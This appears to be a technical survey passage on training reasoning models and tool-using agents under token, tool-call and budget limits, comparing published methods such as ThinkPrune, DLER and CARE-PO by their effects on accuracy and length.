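Raising the cap without changing the reward is the most direct way to tell whether the cap is too low or the reward favours padding. Most published experiments instead lower the cap on a model that already writes at length, then test the model with a much higher cap than it had in training.

### Tightening the cap

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered the cap on three reasoning models. They trained each with GRPO on 2,470 past competition problems and cut every output off at 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens before grading it, so an answer that came after the cut earned no reward. In some runs, they lowered the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They tested every model with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

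The smallest starting model, R1-Distill, has 1.5 billion parameters. It learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and had no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill after another team trained it with reinforcement learning. QwQ has 32 billion parameters and also went through reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems and shows AIME 2024, the hardest set, separately.

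| Starting model | Cap in training | Accuracy | Mean length | AIME accuracy | AIME length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | before pruning | 56.8% | 10,355 | 29.4% | 15,484 |
| | 4,000 | 58.2% | 5,232 | 29.0% | 8,301 |
| | 2,000 | 56.9% | 4,650 | 27.0% | 7,574 |
| | 4,000 to 2,000 in stages | 57.4% | 3,574 | 27.1% | 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR | before pruning | 65.7% | 5,914 | 40.3% | 9,463 |
| | 2,000 | 61.7% | 3,429 | 33.3% | 5,528 |
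| | 4,000 to 2,000 in stages | 63.2% | 3,370 | 36.5% | 5,301 |
| QwQ | before pruning | 85.6% | 8,763 | 78.8% | 13,822 |
| | 2,000 | 82.7% | 4,824 | 73.3% | 8,232 |
| | 4,000 to 2,000 in stages | 82.4% | 4,494 | 72.5% | 7,631 |

Tightening the cap in stages during training shortened R1-Distill's outputs by about two thirds without lowering its average accuracy. Most of that reduction remained when the limit rose to 32,768 tokens, so training under the cap had changed how the policy writes. This is the weaker version of the test because the policy was not trained further under the higher limit.

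The losses in accuracy are small partly because of how Hou and colleagues chose which models to report. From each run, they kept the saved version with the shortest answers, provided that its accuracy on two earlier years of the AIME had fallen by no more than a tenth. A version with even shorter answers but a larger drop in accuracy would not appear in the table.

A model is less accurate when its answers are cut off only at test time than when it has also been trained under a cap. Hou and colleagues give the example of a puzzle that asks for the fewest miles a woman can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. With a budget of 2,000 tokens for reasoning, the original model used 453 tokens understanding the question and 991 checking its work, and gave the wrong answer, 40. After training under a cap, the model used 166 tokens understanding the question and reached the right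 answer, 36. A single example proves little, but the trained model was also more accurate across a range of budgets than the original model forced to stop early.

### Why policies outgrow the cap they trained under

After training under a cap of 2,000 tokens, R1-Distill still averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME problems. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model kept its ability to reason at length when a problem requires it. Training may also have hardly changed its behaviour on such problems. When every unfinished rollout earns zero, a problem changes the policy, and so can teach it to be brief, only if at least one of its 16 rollouts reaches the right answer within the cap. If each rollout has a 5% chance of doing so, all 16 fail 44% of the time. At a 1% chance, they all fail 85% of the time.

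This would explain why halving the cap in one step had so little effect. R1-Distill's answers averaged 5,232 tokens after training at 4,000 and 4,650 after training at 2,000, only 11% fewer. Tightening the cap in stages brought the average down to 3,574. By the time the cap fell to 2,000, the policy had already learned to finish many problems within 3,000 tokens, so more of its attempts could still reach a right answer. But the staged runs also had more rounds of training, with a new choice of saved version after each. The training prompts also stated the limit, and the policy may have come to depend on that instruction.

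DeepScaleR and QwQ lost between two and four percentage points of average accuracy, mostly on hard problems. Staged tightening lowered QwQ's accuracy by 6.3 points on AIME but only 1.3 on MATH500. R1-Distill probably avoided a similar loss because it had never been trained with reinforcement learning, so the gains from its first round could offset the accuracy lost by writing less. Those gains can be much larger without the low caps. DeepScaleR, for example, reached 65.7%.

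The comparison between R1-Distill and DeepScaleR also suggests that the order of training matters. After staged tightening, their answers were about the same length, but DeepScaleR was almost six points more accurate. It may be better to teach a policy to solve problems under a high cap first and lower the cap afterwards. DeepScaleR's developers also used far more training problems, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

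### Why the same cap gives different lengths

*DLER*, from NVIDIA, describes training the same R1-Distill model under a 4,000-token cap, again with zero reward for truncated answers. On AIME 2024, the mean answer length fell from 16,916 tokens to 3,551, and accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. In Hou and colleagues' run with the same cap, answer length fell only to 8,301 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 29%. Both runs treated truncated answers the same way, so the difference came from other parts of the training. *DLER* used about 40,000 problems and changed the algorithm in three ways.

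*DLER* changes how GRPO scales its advantages. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if one rollout in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas if eight are right, each gets +1. Under a tight cap, whether a group has one success or none can depend on whether a single rollout happened to finish in time, and GRPO gives that success almost four times the weight of one in an evenly split group. *DLER* still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which lowers that ratio to less than two. With plain GRPO, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME kept falling as its answers shortened. With the new scaling, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length.

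*DLER* justifies this change by measuring the variance of the advantages before training, which was 0.40 with a 4,000-token cap, 0.32 at 8,000, 0.30 at 12,000 and 0.29 at 16,000. It interprets the increase at lower caps as noise. But rewards of 0 and 1 cannot have an average variance as high as 0.40, so the figures presumably describe advantages after GRPO's division. That division gives a variance of 1 to every group with mixed rewards and 0 to every group with equal ones. The average would then equal the share of problems with mixed results, which is 40% at the lowest cap and 29% at the highest. On this reading, a lower cap mainly means that the model solves only some of the time problems it used to solve every time. The change in scaling could still help, since the recovery in accuracy does not depend on how we interpret the variance.

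*DLER* also raises the upper clipping limit, which restricts how much training can increase a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before training ignores its update. Clipping affected about 1% of tokens, and many of them were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The higher limit allows these rare but useful words to become more common. With it, the variety of the policy's choices recovered after an initial fall instead of declining steadily.

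The last change removes problems from which the policy learns nothing. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every rollout ran past the cap. Later, all 16 were right on almost 40% of problems. *DLER* discards both kinds and draws replacements until the batch is full, as *DAPO* does. As the policy learns to finish sooner, it begins to get a few right answers on harder problems, and those problems enter the batch.

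Without this filter, the mean length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. From a histogram of lengths in that run, one could easily have concluded that the cap no longer mattered. With the filter, length dropped and later climbed, as described earlier, and accuracy recovered fully. The shorter answers had therefore come partly from a lack of training on hard problems. *DLER* suggests that the policy had overfitted to easy ones. Groups with equal rewards have no advantages to learn from, so the easy problems probably had an indirect effect, by taking up places in the batch that harder problems could have used.

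The batch's average length can rise as easy problems drop out, even if the policy writes no more on any given problem, so the later climb does not show that the policy learned to fill its budget on every problem. When the finished 7-billion-parameter model could write up to 32,000 tokens, it averaged 1,634 on the MATH problems and 3,230 on AIME. A policy that padded its answers to the limit would show a much smaller difference between easy and hard problems.

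Over five benchmarks, the full method cut mean answer length by 77% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 69% for the 7-billion-parameter one, and both became more accurate on every benchmark. Both had first been trained by imitation, like R1-Distill in Hou and colleagues' runs. Nemotron, a stronger model with 8 billion parameters and a 6,000-token cap, shortened its answers by only about 55%, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%.

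*DLER* attributes Nemotron's loss of accuracy to public training problems that were too easy for it. To recover the accuracy, the paper adds only the largest quarter of the training's weight changes, multiplied by 0.7, to the original model. AIME accuracy returned to 66.7%, but the answers to those problems grew from 3,867 tokens to 5,013. Training had apparently removed some text that was useful on the hardest problems. Across all benchmarks, the merged model's answers were still 46% shorter than the original's.

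*DLER* also tested a cap that depends on difficulty. During another 150 steps of training, it capped answers at 2,000 tokens for problems the model could solve at least half the time and kept the 4,000-token cap for harder ones. Answers became about 15% shorter for the small model and 10% for the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed on most benchmarks, but the larger model lost 1.7 points on AIME, even though problems that hard would usually have kept the higher cap.

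### Penalties on length instead of a cap

A length penalty can leave a model less accurate than a cap does, even while removing less text. *DLER* compares its small model, trained under the 4,000-token cap, with LC-R1, another model trained from R1-Distill. LC-R1's training rewarded concise answers and gave a bonus for dropping invalid parts of the reasoning. Its answers shrank to about half their original length, and its AIME accuracy fell from 29.8% to 21.0%. *DLER*'s model wrote less than half as much as LC-R1 and scored 34.4%, so brevity alone can't explain LC-R1's loss of accuracy. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

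*DLER* combined its improved algorithm with several published penalties and got better results than the original models. With that algorithm, changing the penalty only traded some accuracy for brevity, or the reverse. *DLER* concludes that the algorithm matters more than the penalty's design. That may be true of well-chosen penalties, but in the earlier experiments with reward models, some subtracted penalties made a policy's answers collapse in length. A hard cap also takes less compute in training, because generation stops at the cap, whereas these penalties need the complete answer.

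If nothing discourages length, a correctness reward can lengthen the reasoning on problems that hardly need any. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that can compress several reasoning steps into one internal vector. Before reinforcement learning, the model used an average of 12.2 reasoning tokens on four sets of elementary mathematics problems. Training for accuracy alone raised the average to 24.3 tokens, with 63.7% accuracy. Training that also preserved the compression kept it at 11.9 tokens, with 63.9% accuracy. On MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic problems, the version trained for accuracy alone wrote almost twice as much as the other and scored slightly lower. These answers were far below any cap, so the unnecessary length would not have shown up as a pile-up there.

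### Raising the cap on a model that had learned to write too much

*Inherited, Not Invented*, which traces how reasoning models come to write the word "wait", includes a comparison in which the cap changed during training as well as at test time. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, fine-tuned on 512 correct solutions full of sentences that open with "Wait". As mentioned earlier, raising its limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens cut its truncation rate from 46.8% to 23.1%. Those rates were measured before any reinforcement learning, so the pile-up came entirely from imitation.

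Raising the token limit at test time distinguishes responses that need more room from those stuck in loops. Going from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens let many responses finish, but the share that repeated themselves barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. If every looping response ran to the limit, loops made up a third of the truncated responses at the lower limit and two thirds at the higher one.

The responses that this model could finish only under the higher cap were seldom right. Accuracy was 45.4% at the lower cap and 45.2% at the higher one, although almost a quarter of all responses had lengths between the two. With 800 responses at each cap, a gain of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, but a large one could not.

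Training under the lower of the two caps produced the better policy. After 400 steps of GRPO with a cap of 3,072 tokens, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and mean length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%, and 18.6% of responses still reached the cap, down from 23.3%. Under the lower cap, nearly half of the responses earned nothing at first, which created a strong incentive to finish early. Each cap was tested in a single run, and the run with the higher cap also used a technique for extending the model's context window. That technique had raised the share of looping responses to 20.4% before training, so it may explain some of the difference.

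A high truncation rate does not always mean that the model should be given more room. In this experiment, half of the responses reached the cap, but a lower cap helped the model unlearn a habit it had copied.

### Raising the cap in stages

Some researchers start with a low cap and raise it during training. In the run by He and colleagues described earlier, the 8K cap first removed text the model didn't need, and the 16K cap then allowed text that helped.

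DeepScaleR's developers also raised the cap in stages during training, starting from R1-Distill. Hou and colleagues measured both models with the same test-time limit of 32,768 tokens, and R1-Distill averaged 10,355 tokens while DeepScaleR averaged 5,914. On AIME, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 40.3% and answers became almost 40% shorter. If the reward had favoured length for its own sake, each increase in the cap should have led to longer answers, and DeepScaleR should have ended up with longer answers than R1-Distill.

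DeepScaleR's answers could nevertheless be shortened with a small loss of accuracy. One round of training with a 4,000-token cap cut their mean length by almost a third, to 4,037 tokens, and lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy on AIME fell more, by 3.1 points. Whether the staged caps had left the answers too long depends on how many extra tokens the designers would accept to keep those points.

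### What extra room is worth at test time

*GlyphBench*, a collection of games in text form for training language models, directly estimates how much a higher cap helps. It tests a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 3,100 reasoning problems from outside the collection, before and after training on 100 of the games. Both versions of the model wrote new answers for each cap.

| Limit on output | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
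|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| 8K tokens | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| 16K tokens | 54.2% | 62.6% |
| 32K tokens | 56.0% | 63.5% |

For the untrained model, each extra thousand tokens added almost four percentage points between 2K and 8K, about 1.3 between 8K and 16K, and only about 0.1 between 16K and 32K. These gains are a version of the cap's shadow price, measured for a fixed policy. More than a fifth of the untrained model's answers still reached the 32K limit, so the truncation rate alone would have made that limit look far too low, even though extra room there added almost nothing.

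The limit also affects comparisons between policies. In the table, training on games appears to add two points at 2K tokens and nine at 8K. The trained policy writes less, so its advantage is largest when its own answers fit within the limit but many of the untrained model's do not.

### Training that moves away from the cap

Reinforcement learning can shorten answers even when the cap leaves plenty of room. The game training cut the truncation rate at 32K by more than two thirds with a cap of only 4,096 tokens for each action, but *GlyphBench* also reports that truncation rates fell for policies trained on mathematics and on programming with a cap of 32,768 tokens.

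*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline under a much lower cap. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on mathematics with a limit of 3,072 tokens. The cap truncated about a tenth of the rollouts at the start, but the rate soon dropped and stayed low for the rest of the 720 steps. In the runs that included a term to keep the policy's choices varied, length later recovered slightly, but truncation did not return.

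Yang and colleagues suggest that truncation creates an implicit pressure against very long answers. A small format reward probably added to that pressure, because an answer that ended with a boxed result earned 0.05 even if the result was wrong. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts finish with wrong boxed answers and the cap truncates the eighth. The seven earn 0.05 each and the eighth earns 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into an advantage of +0.38 for each finished rollout and −2.65 for the truncated one. On a problem that the policy can't solve, the update therefore strongly favours finishing before the cap.

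Like a negative reward for truncation, this also reinforces wrong answers that finish before the cap. A falling truncation rate therefore doesn't prove that reasoning has improved, and Yang and colleagues treat length only as a diagnostic.

Training can also increase truncation. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of responses reaching the limit from 17.8% to 29.1% in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, when the sampling was less random than usual. In the same test, the word "wait" went from 5 occurrences per thousand tokens to 77, probably because the text was stuck in repetition. A different GRPO recipe, run for 400 steps from the same base model, did not make the word more common, so the outcome depended on the recipe as well as the starting model.

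### Where a cap begins to cost accuracy

A cap lowers accuracy when it keeps answers shorter than the length at which they are most often right. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* looks for that length by training many policies with length penalties of different strengths. It covers three small models on mathematics, and one of them also on programming. All runs had a cap of 16K tokens, which truncated fewer than 10% of rollouts at the start. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length to a peak, then levelled off or fell.

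The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best policy with a penalty scored 24.7% and averaged about 6,600 tokens, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% and averaged more than 12,000. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

For each problem, the study also checks whether the most common answer among many samples is right. This measure kept improving with length even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising, so the decline does not mean that longer reasoning leads the model to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a policy writing short answers gives the right result in 30% of its samples and one particular wrong result in 40%. A policy writing longer answers might give the right result in 28%, that wrong result in 20%, and many different wrong results in the rest. Its single answers are slightly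 less accurate, but its most common answer is now right.

Truncation could produce a similar pattern. An answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong without making any particular wrong result more common. The unpenalised policy averaged over 12,000 tokens, close to its training cap, so if the test had a similar limit, many of its answers to hard problems may have been incomplete. The cap would then account for part of the apparent harm from length, and a higher limit would recover some of the lost accuracy.

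The peak would also be a poor choice of cap, because an average of 6,600 tokens includes many much longer answers that a hard limit there would cut off. *DLER* shows that the peak can move. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on AIME with 3,230 tokens as the original model with 13,241. The length a problem seems to need depends on how concisely the policy has learned to write, so a cap that lowers accuracy at first may lower it little after enough training under it.

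The best length also depends on how people will use the model. If they generate many answers and take the most common one, longer reasoning keeps helping after it has stopped improving single answers. If they can check answers and need only one that is right, many short attempts may be better. On AIME 2024, *DLER*'s 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers per problem in 85 seconds, less time than the original model took for one, and at least one of them was right on 83% of the problems. The original model needed 16 answers and 221 seconds to match that. This advantage requires a way to pick out the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program.

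## Training studies of agents with caps on tool calls, turns and tokens

An agent is a model that works on a task over several turns. In a typical turn it writes some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. The model reads that result again on every later turn, so an unneeded call adds to the text it processes for the rest of the task. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to make fewer calls. The tool results it received fell by half, from about 13,100 tokens per question to 6,500, while the total text it processed fell by two thirds, from 104,000 to 35,000.

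### Extra calls that cost nothing

If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, extra tool calls do not themselves lower the reward, just as extra tokens do not when there is no length penalty. A policy that keeps calling tools until it reaches the cap can therefore score as well as one that stops once it has the answer.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found unneeded tool calls even on easy problems. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 90.2% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K set without any tools. After GRPO training with a search engine and a Python interpreter available, it made 1.08 calls per problem and solved 90.8%, so most of the calls were evidently unnecessary.

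Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives the policy little chance to discover this, because few of its rollouts avoid tools altogether. Their method bars tools in at least 2 of the 16 rollouts for each problem. It also penalizes extra calls, more heavily on problems that the policy usually solves. Suppose the full penalty for a rollout's extra calls would halve its reward. The rollout keeps 56% of its reward if 14 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and 94% if only 2 are. The smaller penalty on hard problems lets the policy keep exploring with tools there.

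On questions that require facts from several documents, the 7-billion-parameter model made 2.08 calls with this method and 2.87 with GRPO, and its answers matched the reference answers more closely with this method. On mathematics, the number of calls hardly differed (0.99 and 0.96), and the model still made about one call per GSM8K problem. The policy may have learned to answer directly only when told to, because Chen and colleagues produced the rollouts without tools by adding an instruction not to use tools.

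### Rewards that pay for extra calls

Some trainers reward an agent for completing the expected steps of a task. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models to use 20 simulated services, such as banking and email. For each task, they knew which calls a correct solution makes, and they treated those calls as the expected steps. Part of the reward, called coverage, is the share of these steps that a rollout completes in a workable order. An extra call can raise coverage by completing a missing step, but it cannot undo a step that already counts.

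Suppose a task needs four calls and the policy has no way to determine which of two tools the last step requires. Picking one at random gives an average coverage of 0.875, and calling both gives 1. The extra call therefore raises average coverage by 0.125, even though one of the two calls is bound to be wrong.

To offset this, Abdelaziz and colleagues subtract a penalty when a rollout exceeds 1.5 times the expected number of calls, rounded up. A rollout can therefore make six calls without penalty on a task expected to need four. The allowance leaves room for calls that look something up or recover from an error.

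With their settings, each call beyond the sixth lowers the total reward by 0.0125, and completing one more of the four steps raises it by 0.125. Ignoring small effects on other parts of the reward, a seventh call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step. Although the penalty per call is mild, the total penalty incurred shrank towards zero during training in three of their four models, so those policies evidently learned to avoid most calls beyond the sixth.

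Abdelaziz and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without the slack, so that the penalty began at the fifth call of a four-call task. It scored 22.4% on BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of multi-step tool use, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the slack. A model trained with no penalty scored 25.0%, so a penalty that began too early seems to have been worse than none. They did not report how many calls the policies made in this ablation. The score also fell by 6.4 points when a different model wrote the training conversations, so a gap of this size can have other causes.

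Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a call count from an experiment in *Making Every Tool Call Count*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using three tools: cropping, image search and text search. For each training question, a stronger model listed the pieces of evidence needed for the answer. The full reward increases when a call targets one of these pieces and when the model extracts the information from the result, and it decreases for off-target and repeated calls.

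Long and colleagues then removed the reward for extracting information and the penalty for repeats. The model made 5.36 calls per question, up from 1.55 under the full reward, and its accuracy on search questions fell from 59.4% to 34.6%. During training, the reward for using tools rose sharply after about 100 steps, while the reward for right answers collapsed. In one example, the model's first search returned a video game's console release date, but the model searched for the same date eight more times.

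A model rewarded only for right answers made 3.11 tool calls per question. Its accuracy averaged 69.6% across all the benchmarks, compared with 69.7% for the model trained with the full reward. The answer-only model had a smaller training set, so the comparison is rough, but half of its calls seem to have added nothing to its accuracy.

### What the unneeded calls look like

Ye and colleagues looked for unnecessary tool calls in 221 trajectories on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web searches, calculations and reading files. The trajectories came from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, before any further training. Another model judged whether each call was removable, meaning that deleting it or merging it with a neighbouring call would not break the chain of evidence for the answer.

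Of the 221 trajectories, 183 (82.8%) contained at least one removable call, and 68% of all calls were removable. The larger model had removable calls in 80.2% of its trajectories, only slightly less than the smaller model's 85.7%. Ye and colleagues sorted the waste into three kinds, and a trajectory could contain more than one kind.

| Kind of waste | Share of the 183 trajectories | Wrong answers in those trajectories |
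|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned nothing new and relevant | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-copies of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Side searches made while a useful clue went unused | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The waste may not have caused the wrong answers it is linked with, because hard questions probably lead to more of both. The judge could also see how each search turned out. A search that found nothing may still have been a sensible attempt, so 68% is an upper estimate of the share of calls a well-trained agent would have avoided.

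Some repeated calls formed loops that often continued until the model reached the cap. With a limit of 20 calls, 15.6% of the smaller model's trajectories used all 20, and almost all of these ended in wrong answers. In one such trajectory, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. Six calls returned a link to a relevant World Bank table, but the model never opened it. A higher cap would probably not have helped a trajectory like this, although Ye and colleagues did not test one.

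### Pricing calls against a reference budget

Ye and colleagues set the penalty for a call according to how many calls a task should need. Before training, a judge model reduces a successful trajectory for each task to the shortest chain of steps that still supports the answer, and lists the evidence those steps must find. A second prompt checks that an agent could finish in that many steps. The length of the chain becomes the task's reference budget. The 300 training tasks had reference budgets of 3 to 5 calls, although the original trajectories had used 7 to 12.

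A right answer receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as u rises. The penalty u is the number of calls divided by the reference budget, plus the share of the listed evidence that the agent did not find. Exact repeats of a call count twice.

On a task with a reference budget of four calls and γ equal to 1, a right answer that finds all the evidence earns 1.23 with two calls, 1.00 with four and 0.62 with eight. A lucky guess with no calls earns 1.00, because the missing evidence lowers the reward by as much as four calls would have. A wrong answer earns at most 0.45, for evidence found, and nothing if the agent made no calls. Since every right answer earns at least 0.5, an agent can never gain by saving calls if doing so turns a right answer into a wrong one.

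On GAIA, the smaller model's calls fell from 8.26 to 3.42 per question when it was prompted to use low effort, while its success rate hardly changed (40.2% to 39.8%). The share of trajectories that used all 20 calls fell from 15.6% to 1.4%, and that drop accounted for more than half of the calls saved. The 27-billion-parameter model's calls fell by about half, from 10.66 to 5.20 per question, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

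The same reward also removed useful calls. The judge considered 21% of the calls that disappeared from the smaller model's GAIA trajectories necessary. This model also became less accurate on four sets of questions that mostly need only two steps. On one set, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. This report counts an excess as fixed only if quality holds, so the smaller model's excess was not fixed on those four sets. The larger model's accuracy did not fall significantly on any of them.

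### Collapse to no calls

A penalty on tool calls can lead a policy to make almost none. Ye and colleagues compared their method with OTC-PO, an earlier method that compares the number of calls in each rollout with the fewest in any correct rollout in its group. With a 27-billion-parameter model, OTC-PO first cut calls on GAIA to 5.57 per question and kept the success rate at 52.1%. After step 300 of training, calls fell to 0.01 per rollout. A longer run ended the same way, and the success rate on the training tasks also fell.

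OTC-PO's standard tightens as the policy improves. If the best rollout in a group uses three tool calls and a later one succeeds with two, two becomes the new standard, and a lucky guess can lower it to zero. The reference budget, by contrast, stays fixed throughout training, so shorter trajectories do not tighten it.

A moving standard doesn't always lead to collapse. Policies trained with OTC-PO did not collapse at 4 or 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also compare the number of calls in a rollout with the fewest in a correct one, and their policies still made about two calls on factual questions. Their method reduces the penalty on calls when most of a group's rollouts fail, because that is when tools are most needed.

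Once a policy has stopped calling tools, GRPO does little to make it start again. If all eight rollouts for a task make no calls and fail, every advantage is zero. Ye and colleagues therefore add a ninth member to each group, the successful trajectory from which they derived the reference budget. If this trajectory used ten calls on a task with a budget of four, its reward is 0.55 and its advantage is +2.83, while each of the eight failures has an advantage of −0.35. Training then makes the failures less likely and the calls that led to the answer more likely.

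When the policy does well, the added trajectory usually scores below the group's average, and Ye and colleagues set its advantage to zero. The trajectory can therefore prevent collapse without teaching the policy to imitate ten-call solutions. At all three model sizes, fewer than 3% of rollouts in the last fifth of training made no calls. Every run included the added trajectory, so it is uncertain how much of this stability came from it and how much from the fixed budget or the penalty for missing evidence.

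### Ten rewards for staying within a budget

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven objectives for training agents to let users set a budget for each task. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent carries out everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls imitation apps, such as a music player or a payment service. In BabyAI, it follows instructions in a grid of rooms that it knows only from text descriptions.

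The budgets in AppWorld limited steps, API calls (requests to the apps) or tokens, and those in BabyAI limited turns. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw how much was left after every turn. Each policy trained in one environment with limits on one resource, using six budgets.

One of the eleven objectives rewarded only task success. Lamb and colleagues based the AppWorld budgets on what the policy trained with this objective used. For the larger model, half of that policy's rollouts took 22 steps or fewer, and 90% took 29 or fewer, although the environment allowed 40. Leaving steps unpenalized had therefore not produced a large pile-up at the cap.

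Lamb and colleagues use two measures. Success within budget is the probability that the agent solves the task without exceeding its budget. Natural compliance is the probability that it finishes within budget when nothing forces it to stop, whether or not it succeeds. An agent that always gave up immediately would score 100% on natural compliance and 0% on success within budget.

The table lists the ten objectives that depend on the budget. Under most of them, a right answer within budget earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The middle columns give the reward for a rollout that spends 1.5 times its budget. Mean regret is the average gap, in percentage points, between an objective's success rate within budget and the best objective's rate at the same budget, so lower is better.

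| Training rule | Right answer, 1.5 times the budget | Wrong answer, 1.5 times the budget | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge that grows linearly with the overspend | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |
| Stop the rollout at the budget | cannot occur | cannot occur | 7.56 |
| Learned price for overspending | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Fixed reward of −1 for overspending | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Reward for success that decays with the overspend | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
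| S-shaped charge that begins before the budget | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| S-shaped charge that begins at the budget | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Linear charge from the first unit spent | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Zero reward for overspending | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Learned price plus linear charge on the overspend | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |

A success that comes after the budget is exceeded earns nothing whether training stops rollouts at the budget or gives them zero reward for overspending, yet regret was 7.56 with the hard stop and 3.33 with zero reward. The two methods train the policy on different text. With a hard stop, training contains no steps beyond the budget. With zero reward, the agent continues past the budget, and if another rollout in its group succeeded in time, training makes all of the overspending rollout's steps less likely, including the late ones. A hard stop also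 guarantees compliance during training, so behaviour there can't show whether the policy has learned to stop by itself.

A fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget generally gave the highest natural compliance, but its regret was 6.00. This penalty can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing in time and will otherwise exceed its budget. Carrying on has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, so the agent does better to give up and earn 0. Under the zero-reward rule, carrying on has an expected reward of 0.4.

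The learned penalty applies to every rollout that exceeds its budget. For each budget, training raises the penalty when more than 5% of rollouts exceed the budget and lowers it when fewer do. This penalty alone gave a regret of 7.46. Combining it with a second penalty that grows with the size of the excess gave the best result, a regret of 2.92.

Combining the penalties helps when every rollout in a group fails and exceeds the budget. One penalty is then the same for each rollout, so it cancels when training subtracts the group's mean reward, but the linear penalty still differs between them. With a budget of ten steps, a rollout of 12 steps loses 0.10 and one of 18 loses 0.40, so the policy learns to exceed the budget by less. The linear penalty did worst by itself, probably because it is too small. It never takes more than 0.5 from a right answer, so a late success always gets a higher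 reward than a failure within budget.

These rankings are approximate because most results come from one training run per rule and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the linear-charge run with different random seeds, success within budget varied by about ten points at intermediate budgets. The gap between 2.92 and 3.33 is too small to favour the more complicated rule over withholding the reward.

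Models trained with the better rules outperformed models that had no budget training. With a generous budget of 36 steps, the untrained models solved only 37% and 19% of AppWorld tasks in time, even though they were given the same information about their budgets. Training on task success alone helped, but the resulting policy used about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated. The better rules kept their advantage at step and call budgets outside the training range, on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks.

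### Several calls in one step

A step in AppWorld is one block of code, however many API calls it contains. Lamb and colleagues counted the calls per step in trajectories that finished within their step budgets. Under three of the better rules, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The policy trained only on task success made about one call per step at every budget.

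The prompt for every policy told the agents to put independent calls in the same block, so they did not discover this by themselves. The untrained model already made 1.45 calls per step at a budget of 15. Training on task success alone reduced this to 1.03, perhaps because extra steps carried no penalty and an agent that makes one call at a time can check each result. Budget training made the agents follow the prompt's advice, more closely when steps were scarce.

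The step budget therefore moved some calls into fewer steps, but the total number of calls probably did not grow. An agent that used all ten steps at 1.9 calls each would make 19 calls, fewer than the ordinary policy's median of 22. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks that agents finish within ten steps are probably easier.

Batching can also reduce accuracy. In BabyAI, a turn may contain several moves, but the agent sees nothing between them, and one unrecognised move cancels the whole block and still uses up the turn. In an AppWorld example, an agent with two steps left put several deletions into one block, so it could not have checked the first deletion before the others ran.

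### Effort levels in released models

Developers of released models use rewards of this kind to offer different levels of effort. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model, trained a separate expert model for each effort level in agent tasks, using a reward that drops in a single step at the limit. They then trained one model to imitate all the experts. Lamb and colleagues base their fixed reward of −1 on this practice, and take their linear penalty on all usage from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model.

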